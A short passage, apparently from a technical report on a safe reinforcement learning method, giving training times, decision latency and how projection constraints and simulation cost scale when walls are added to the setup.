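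Training the backup policy took 40 minutes on one graphics card, and training on the task took almost 13 hours. Each decision afterwards took 0.62 milliseconds. When Yun and colleagues added two walls to the setup, which already had a ceiling, the number of constraints in the projection rose from 110 to 312, but training on the task took only 13% longer. The computation needed to simulate the backup policy grows with the cube of the number of state variables.
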